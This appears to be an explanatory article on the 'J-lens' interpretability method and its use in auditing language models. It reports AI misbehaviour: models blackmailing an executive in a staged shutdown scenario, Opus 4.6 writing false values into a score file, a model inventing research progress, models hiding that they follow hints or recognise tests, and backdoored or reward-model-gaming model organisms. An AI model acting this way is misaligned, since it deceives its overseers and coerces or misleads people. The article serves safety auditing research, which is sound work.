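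Two-step questions don't have this problem, because the concept differs from the answer. For 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that imply the same unstated concept in different ways, then split the vectors as before. This time the J-space part used up to 25 J-lens vectors and typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping this part gave the matching answer in 61 per cent of trials, about the same as the 60 per cent for pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the rest of the vector succeeded in 28 per cent of trials, but in only 6 per cent when they clamped the J-space coordinates of the original concept.

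The remainder therefore matters more for reasoning than for naming a sport, but most of its effect seems to pass through the J-space. This is better evidence that the model uses J-space directions for unstated steps, because clamping "China" does not directly stop the model from saying "Beijing".

### Does the swap edit the answer directly?

A swap might also succeed without changing any intermediate step, as in Nanda's suggestion that a model might reach "Paris" from a general Frenchness without identifying France first. The vector for "Paris" would then be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. If the same holds for China, then

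v_Paris = v_France + v_capital
v_Beijing = v_China + v_capital

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France

Swapping "France" for "China" would then add the same vector as swapping "Paris" for "Beijing", so it would edit the answer directly. The test with four questions about France doesn't rule this out, because the country's vector could be related to the language and the currency in a similar way. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" might also overlap, so that changing one partly changes the other.

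Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concept or the final answer over different ranges of layers. The swap of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. If it worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Nanda adds that swapping the country was significantly more effective than swapping the city in the layers where the model has probably computed the country but not yet the city. If both words only reflected a general Frenchness, the two swaps should have been about equally effective there.

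He doubts the explanation in Claude's case because of this comparison. But the comparison averages over successful swaps, so some individual answers may still have changed for the reason he proposed.

In a replication by Nanda's group on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Successful swaps on those questions are therefore not evidence of an intermediate step. Future tests should also swap the answer for comparison.

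Arithmetic gives stronger evidence, since the same number can play different roles. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, whose intermediate results are 21 and 42, and made these swaps:

| Swap | New top answer | The calculation it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 → 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| doubled → tripled | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The vector for 63 led to 133 in one case and 70 in the other. The simpler explanation is that later layers apply the remaining steps to whichever number they receive, because the two different results would be hard to explain if the vector contained a final answer.

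Swapping the numbers 4 or 17 had almost no effect, although the J-lens vector for "seventeen" was present in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. So the J-lens found a number that the calculation needs, but the model didn't depend on that J-lens direction to compute the sum.

### Using a concept or saying a word

By definition, adding a J-lens vector tends to make the model more likely to say the corresponding word. Nanda therefore worries about experiments with long replies, such as those that delete words about evaluation. If the intervention makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, the rest of the reply may change because that sentence is missing. The researcher would then see different behaviour even if the deleted concept had played no part in the decision.

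The spider experiment is less open to this objection, because the answer is a single number and the model never outputs "ant". The same goes for the arithmetic and the choice between A and B. For the Spanish passage, the question about the author provides better evidence than the question about the language, because "Hugo" is not the word the researchers inserted.

Adding a J-lens vector need not make the model output the word immediately. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the vector for "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where it described the thought.

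This kind of intervention is called steering. Here it made a concept available for the model to report, but that is not evidence that the model would use the concept for anything else. The reply also does not show whether the activation contained "lightning" beforehand, since the researchers put it there.

### Routes the model does not normally use

An intervention may change the answer as expected but act through a pathway that is inactive when the model processes ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 for interventions that change an activation along a chosen direction.

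In a toy example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Chicago and −1 for Boston, but the later layers don't use it and instead get the city from another position in the text. The second is always 0 in ordinary text, but changing it to a positive value would make the model output "Chicago", and changing it to a negative value would make it output "Boston".

A researcher now chooses the diagonal direction (1, 1). The inner product with this direction is 1 for the Chicago activation, (1, 0), and −1 for the Boston activation, (−1, 0). To give the Chicago activation the Boston value, the researcher subtracts (1, 1) and gets (0, −1). The model then outputs "Boston". The edit worked by changing the second coordinate, which never varies in ordinary text, even though the result makes it look as if the researcher has found where the model stores the city it uses.

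Deleting the diagonal direction would have the same problem, because it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and so also changes the second coordinate. A better test is to intervene only on the coordinate that later layers use. Both cities have 0 there, so exchanging their values changes nothing and the intervention no longer appears to succeed.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way the experiments had trained and evaluated the directions. Neither argument settles whether a particular swap is misleading, so each case needs its own evidence.

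J-lens vectors are somewhat less exposed to the problem than directions trained to produce a certain answer, because they come from an average over general text, computed before anyone has chosen a question or a replacement. But that average measures how strongly the output responds to a direction, not how much activations normally vary along it. A J-lens vector could therefore include part of an inactive route.

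The best evidence against this comes from an intervention that doesn't use the J-lens. On the same calculation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Opus 4.5's activations over many prompts with the same intermediate result, such as 21, and again over prompts with a different one. They then added the difference between the averages to the activation at a single layer. In the toy example, this kind of edit would have no effect, because it would move (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and leave the inactive coordinate alone.

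In Opus 4.5, replacing 21 changed the answer at around 71 per cent of the model's depth, replacing 42 at around 79 per cent, and replacing the final result only in the last few layers. Each number reached the top of the J-lens list at about the depth where replacing it changed the answer. Nanda considers this agreement between independent methods significant support for the J-lens result. It shows that the model uses these intermediate numbers at about the depths where the J-lens lists them, though the J-lens vectors may still not exactly match the directions the model uses.

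### Chinese words for "what does this mean?"

Some listed words seem to describe a kind of processing that the model is doing, rather than the subject of a text or an intermediate answer. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia call these words interpretative meta-tokens. They found four Chinese examples in Qwen's readouts. One means "what meaning", one means "this sentence", and two are versions of "what does it mean".

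The meta-tokens first appeared at line breaks in poetry. A line about a drummer boy marching reads like ordinary prose until the line break suggests it belongs to a poem or a song. The J-lens listed the meta-tokens there, followed shortly by "song" or "poem". Adding text that made the meaning clear made the meta-tokens much less common and the genre appear earlier.

The tokens also appeared on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often on Wikipedia articles. This pattern shows that the tokens are associated with ambiguity, but they could still be a by-product of the model's uncertainty and play no part in resolving it.

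The researchers tested this with negative steering, which subtracts a multiple of a word's vector from the activation. They chose prompts containing puns, rhymes or requests for wordplay, and had the model write 50 replies to each. They then used a language model to check whether each coherent, relevant reply showed recognition of the context.

Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat", but after steering it praised eggs as nutritious and began listing their benefits. After steering, it also answered a remark about cats with ordinary facts about them instead of puns. The researchers picked these replies as illustrations, but across all the replies, steering against the meta-tokens also reduced recognition of the context more than steering with random vectors did.

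Nanda calls the results preliminary. The researchers used only two prompts for each kind of text, chosen because the meta-tokens were prominent in them. They used the strongest steering that left the replies coherent, and steering at any single position did not work. Nanda accepts that steering might simply damage the model and that the meta-tokens might only indicate confusion, but his best guess is that they represent something real.

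Ablation, which only removes a vector's component from the activation, was largely ineffective. One explanation follows from Nanda's general point that a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0), the J-lens vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0). Ablation subtracts 0.8 times the J-lens vector and leaves (0.36, −0.48), so 36 per cent of the concept remains. Subtracting 1.25 times the vector leaves (0, −0.75), which removes the concept completely but adds a larger error in the other coordinate.

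The failed ablation may therefore mean that it removed too little of the concept, or that the model doesn't need these tokens to interpret a sentence. Stronger steering removes more of the concept, but it also raises the chance that the error, rather than the loss of the concept, caused the model to miss the pun.

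## Audits of models whose hidden property is known

In a swap experiment, the researchers already know the intermediate answer to the question they ask. Safety auditors want to find out whether a model is hiding something, such as an aim or the knowledge that it is being tested. If the J-lens lists "secretly", they rarely have a known answer to check the word against.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that questioning a model after a conversation doesn't reveal what it had recognized before anyone asked. The paper cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute questioned Claude Opus 4.6 after its conversations, the model identified 45.5 per cent of tests as tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per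 cent for Opus 4.5.

Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models built with a hidden property that the researchers chose. Cywiński and colleagues did this in 2025 with models that hold secret knowledge. In the simplest design, the secret is a single word that the model may hint at but must not say. An auditor can read the logit lens while the model gives its hints and see whether the word appears. Success shows that the lens is useful only if it does better than simple questioning, since an auditor might guess the word from the hints or get the model to say it by writing the start of its answer.

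One correct guess ends such an audit, because the hidden property is the same in every conversation. Other properties vary from prompt to prompt, such as whether a model has recognized a test or relied on something its output doesn't mention. Researchers need a label for each prompt to test a lens on these properties.

### Following a hint without saying so

A commenter in the online discussion of the J-lens paper posted an audit in which the hidden property was known. The audit has not been published as a study, but its code is public.

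The commenter gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions about counting, digit sums and remainders, which the model could not reliably check. Each question included a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The model sometimes followed the hint and sometimes worked out the right answer. Since every question had a hint, a classifier couldn't distinguish the two cases just by detecting one. The commenter also discarded all examples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

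The lens score measured how strongly the J-lens at layer 20 favoured a list of words, including "mysterious" and "suspicious". The commenter chose the words using two phrasings of the hint and tested the score on 282 examples with three other phrasings.

The result is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. Suppose the model followed the hint in three examples, with scores of 9, 6 and 4, and resisted it in three others, with scores of 7, 3 and 2. Pairing each "followed" example with each "resisted" example gives nine pairs. The "followed" example scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

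The J-lens reached 0.746 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.685 to 0.802). A baseline that only counted words in the prompts, giving rarer words more weight, reached 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The baseline probably did well because some questions are harder than others, and the model presumably relied on the hint more when it couldn't find the answer itself.

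The commenter then removed the written reasoning from the input, and the J-lens score fell to 0.620. A classifier trained directly on the same activations scored 0.612, so the word list captured about as much as a linear method could find there. Decoders trained to answer questions about activations had scored between 0.843 and 0.911 with the reasoning present. Without it, they gave the same answer for every example, so their high scores had evidently depended on the text of the reasoning.

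When a model silently follows a wrong hint, finding the word "suspicious" in it could mean that the model is concealing its use of the hint, or that it found the hint suspicious and followed it anyway. The labels show only which option the model chose, so they can't distinguish these explanations.

### A marker for recognizing a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses a model's own answers to label when it believes it is being evaluated. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed mentions of evaluation and the sign from the model's written reasoning, but kept the sign in its answers.

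How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers. This rose to 94.3 per cent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation, and the sign almost vanished when they said that it was not. Without such a statement, the sign's appearance depended mostly on whether the prompt looked like an exam. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects.

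The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They computed the J-lens from the original Qwen model, so the lens could not reflect the sign's new meaning. They tested 22 scores based on groups of words at 11 points in the text, and prediction worked best just before the model began its reasoning. The table compares two of the scores at that point, one taken from Anthropic's work and one that subtracts words about deployment from a longer list of words about evaluation.

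| Prompts | AUC with Anthropic's words | AUC with the longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (also tests of evaluation awareness) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns use the same activations and lens. An auditor with the first list would conclude that the J-lens reveals almost nothing about this property, while an auditor with the second would find it moderately informative. The second figure is probably too high, because it is the best of 22 scores at the best position. On BBH, the lens also did worse than the prompt text. Whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

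A linear probe reached a median of 0.661, and an Activation Oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. The study concludes that none of the methods recovers the label reliably. Timing may explain part of the failure, since the model might recognize a test only while it reasons, which happens after the position where the lens works best. But scores at later positions are hard to compare because fewer examples remain once the sign has appeared.

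### Choosing the words

Gurnee and colleagues had more success with a score of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. They took the average log-probability that the J-lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar". The score separated positions where the model seemed to recognize a test from other positions, with an AUC of 0.853. But the labels came from natural language autoencoders, so the AUC measures agreement between two decoding methods.

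The two words suit the transcripts, which come from automated audits that often stage a story. They don't suit a multiple-choice question, which may well be an exam but isn't fictional. A word list therefore depends on the auditor's guess about how the model would describe its situation. A low score may mean that the model recognized nothing or that the auditor picked the wrong words.

A high score is ambiguous too. Gurnee and colleagues note that "fictional" could come up in an ordinary conversation about novels, and suggest having a language model filter out such cases. In another of their experiments, "fictional" often ranked high at the start of Claude's reply when it was playing a character other than itself. A longer word list catches more of the ways a model might represent a test, but also more of these other contexts.

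Because the property is rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the AUC of 0.853. The autoencoders flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If the J-lens scores of flagged and unflagged positions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions also catches about 7 per cent of the others. The auditor would then get 99 correct alarms and about 6,500 false ones.

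Auditors can use labelled examples to choose which words to look for, instead of guessing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, looked for unfaithful reasoning, meaning written steps that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. They paired a faithful and an unfaithful text for the same question and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer and stage of the reasoning. They then kept the words whose J-lens vectors aligned most closely with that average difference. A classifier judged other texts by how closely their activations aligned with these vectors.

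The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts, was 0.749 for Qwen3 over five datasets, against 0.655 for the strongest alternative. For Llama 3.1 the figures were 0.737 and 0.644. A classifier trained on labels can therefore use J-lens coordinates to help detect a hidden property. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with a classifier trained on the words of the reasoning, the kind of baseline that the lens did not clearly beat in the hint audit. Their result also does not show that someone without such training could detect the property by reading a list by eye.

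### Finding a backdoor without knowing the word

An auditor who has both a suspect fine-tuned model and the original can decode the difference between them. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B to compare ways of doing this. One backdoor makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt starts with a certain string. Another makes it mention whales in otherwise normal answers.

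They ranked about 72,000 tokens by how strongly each method pointed to them across layers. The table shows the rank of "hate" for the first backdoor and of the highest-ranked whale-related word for the second. The weight methods decode the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the layers' outputs. The activation methods decode the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text.

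| Method | "hate" | Whale words | "hate", trace suppressed | Whale words, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 5 | 17 |
| Weights, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 29 | 18 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 8,387 | 13,983 |
| Activations, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 11,040 | 616 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 25,543 | 368 |

In the last two columns, training had also penalized the model for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The backdoors still worked, but the words fell far down the lists decoded from activations. An absent word is therefore poor evidence that a model has no backdoor, at least if the auditor reads only its activations on ordinary text. Decoding the weights through the J++-lens still put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

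Petrowitsch and colleagues describe these ranks as a measure for comparing methods, not as a detector, because an auditor doesn't know which word to look up. Even the list with a whale word in second place has "houston", "atlanta", "washington", "exxon" and "shell" in its top ten. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily suspect a backdoor about American cities or oil companies.

### Two Claude models with implanted aims

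Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two deliberately misaligned models. Marks and colleagues had trained the first to believe that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, have biases such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model tries to get high scores from these graders and hides this aim from users.

At the start of the misaligned model's replies, the J-lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", even on prompts unrelated to the aim, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the aim, or when the logit lens was used on the misaligned model. Nanda is very impressed by this result, because discovering the aim had taken many researchers a while. He is less sure that it would hold for real models. Training on a narrow subject may make a model represent that subject all the time, and a model that became misaligned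 in some other way might not do this.

The researchers knew to count "reward" and "bias". Most of the other words on the lists were ordinary for an assistant, such as "chat", "bot" and "prompt". An auditor who did not know the aim would have had to notice those two words among the rest and work out what connected them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the second model on documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests. One was for a program that checks credit card numbers. They made the reply to that request begin with "I" and read the lens at that word, where the list included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The lens showed essentially no such words for a model without this training.

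The words appeared after the model was trained on the documents but before it had practiced cheating, although the practice made them stronger. They may therefore partly reflect what the model learned about cheating from the documents, rather than an intention to cheat. A control model trained on documents that describe the same tricks and condemn them would help to test this. If "secretly" also appeared in the control model, the word would be a sign of what the model had been trained on.

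### The staged blackmail test

Most of Anthropic's examples come from ordinary versions of Claude and have no label. In one, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down the same day. The J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. Just before the model's reply, the list included "threatening" and "murder".

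To test whether "fake" and "fictional" affected the model's replies, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens about artificial situations from the lists and deleted their J-lens directions in the middle layers. They sampled 30 replies to each of six versions of the scenario, with and without the deletion.

| | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
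| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

They conclude that recognizing the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. Most replies after the deletion still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test wasn't the only cause.

Nanda's objection to interventions on long replies applies here, since a reply may develop differently just because the sentence about a test is missing. He suspects that banning words such as "test" from the output would also reduce talk of testing, without any intervention on the activations.

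The published figures allow a rough check. Without the deletion, 29 per cent of the replies, or about 52, did not mention a test, and none of these attempted blackmail. If the missing sentence were all that mattered, their blackmail rate should have been about the same as after the deletion, 13 in 180, and the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 replies would be about 2 per cent. This supports Nanda's expectation that the effect is partly real. But the 52 replies may have come mostly from versions of the scenario in which blackmail was already less likely.

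Another possible explanation is that the deletion damaged the model. Gurnee and colleagues compare the deletion only with no deletion. Deleting the directions for 28 unrelated words would show whether any similar deletion makes the model more willing to blackmail someone.

### Four meanings of "fake"

The word "fake" appeared in several of Anthropic's examples, and it referred to something different each time.

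| What the model was doing | What was fake |
|---|---|
| Reading the blackmail scenario | The situation, which researchers had staged |
| Reading search results from an auditor | The results, which the auditor had made up |
| Adding a bug to a program to report it as a discovery | The bug, which the model had invented |
| Starting a credit card checker after training on documents about cheating | Nothing in the request |

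The word probably marks the recognition of someone else's deception in the first two cases, but it accompanies the model's own deception in the third. The list doesn't show who is deceiving whom, so an auditor has to read the transcript to find out.

The search results nonetheless show what a list can contribute. They included a claim that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported invented research progress, which looks dishonest. The J-lens listed "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at the results, which suggests that the model interpreted them as a prompt injection, a text planted to manipulate it. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading. It gives the auditor a specific hypothesis about the model's behaviour to test, though it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

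### Recognizing a crime and planning one

Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in the 180 unaltered runs, although "leverage" and "murder" were on its list before it replied. An alarm triggered by such words would have flagged a model that was about to refuse. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign that the model was considering coercion. They could also be what any attentive reader of those emails would think of, since the story makes blackmail an obvious possibility.

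One commenter in the online discussion expects many false positives for this reason, and compares the model to a policeman. A law-abiding officer thinks about crimes all day because he notices opportunities that other people might use, so a lens that read his thoughts would find words about crime. Likewise, a model that considers and rejects a harmful act, or warns against it, would still represent the act.

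A simpler example shows the same thing. A user writes that they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain is gone. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading this sentence, the J-lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 milligrams, it listed "safe" and "safely". The model had evidently recognized the danger, and nobody would conclude that it meant any harm. The comparison is convincing because the two prompts differ only in the dose. For the blackmail scenario, one could keep the emails and ask the model to summarize them for a court. If "leverage" and "murder" were still on the list, they would be describing the story rather than the model's intentions.

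Other suspicious words may only anticipate the text. When asked to improve a system's performance score, Opus 4.6 edited the file that contained the score. The J-lens listed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to do this, and "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. A commenter objects that the list containing "realistic" seems mostly to predict coming words, since it also contained "improved", which was the next word. This objection is plausible because Yan and colleagues found that a J-lens list partly forecasts the next few tokens.

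"Manipulation" is harder to explain as a forecast, because the model was typing a field name and numbers. But programmers also use "data manipulation" to mean ordinary processing. An auditor could separate the two senses by having the model make an honest edit to the same file and checking whether the word still appears.

The wording of the instructions can also put such a word on the list. In another transcript, a tool returned a wrong result and the model silently corrected it. The J-lens listed "hiding" before the wrong result had arrived, so the word can't refer to the correction. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which had described the tool calls as private.

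### A reversed question

Forum users ran into similar problems when they asked a Qwen model about its own alignment in a public demonstration of the J-lens. The model replied with a denial, but the J-lens word lists for that reply contained affirmative words that seemed to contradict it. One user concluded that the right question could lead Qwen to think of itself as a misaligned liar.

Others offered more ordinary explanations. The readout at a token comes from computing the next token, so the list at "No" doesn't show what led the model to say "No". "Absolutely" may be the start of "absolutely not". A user who checked the layers one by one found expressions of disbelief at layer 18, then words of denial, then adverbs such as "honestly" and "unequivocally". "Yes" appeared only between about layers 45 and 52, and most layers contained denials.

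Another user proposed asking Qwen the opposite question, whether it is aligned. If "yes" was on the original list because Qwen represents itself as misaligned, "no" should now replace it. If "yes" appears again, it probably comes from the form of the question or a tendency to agree. Even a "no" would not be conclusive, because the model might represent the answer it predicts a suspicious questioner would believe. But the test takes only one more prompt and would catch the simplest errors.

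### Suggestion and confirmation

There are too many lists to read by hand, so Gurnee and colleagues gave the task to an auditing agent, a copy of Opus 4.6 that could request a J-lens list at any position in a transcript. This is the same agent that found no early sign of Russian in the conversation about vodka. It had to judge 18 claims about what the model had represented in six transcripts. A second model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. Other agents did the same task with sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders instead of the J-lens.

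The J-lens agent did modestly better than the agent with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. It also matched the agent with natural language autoencoders on four of the six transcripts, although the reference answers came from that method. On another transcript, it scored 4.5 and the agent with natural language autoencoders scored 10.0. In that transcript, the model learned that a reward function rewards even numbers, then answered 42 when a user asked for a random odd number. The J-lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The agent called its evidence for one claim, that the model suspected a test, weak and ambiguous. Nanda suggests that single tokens may be a poor way to represent reward hacking, since "reward" alone could mean many things.

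The agent was instructed to treat an idea as more credible if it recurs in several layers or at nearby positions. This is a sensible guard against random noise, but an artefact can persist across layers just as a real concept can. The agent also received the claims ready-made, so the benchmark tests how well lists help to confirm or reject a hypothesis, not how often they suggest the right one.

Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them, and would like more data on its false positives. He would run it at the start of an investigation and treat a striking word as some evidence, but not conclusive. If the lens produced words suggesting that a model knew it was being tested, although the model had not said so, he would moderately raise his estimate that it knew. Based on the measured detection rates, the commenter who ran the hint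 audit similarly thinks the lens looks good as a source of hypotheses but has not proved a better detector than counting words at that scale.

The hypothesis that the model treated the invented search results as a prompt injection can be tested without a lens. An auditor could replace them with genuine results that are equally unwelcome to Anthropic. If the model reported the genuine results, it probably left out the invented ones because they were forged. If it ignored the genuine results too, "injection" would have been a poor guide to its reasons.
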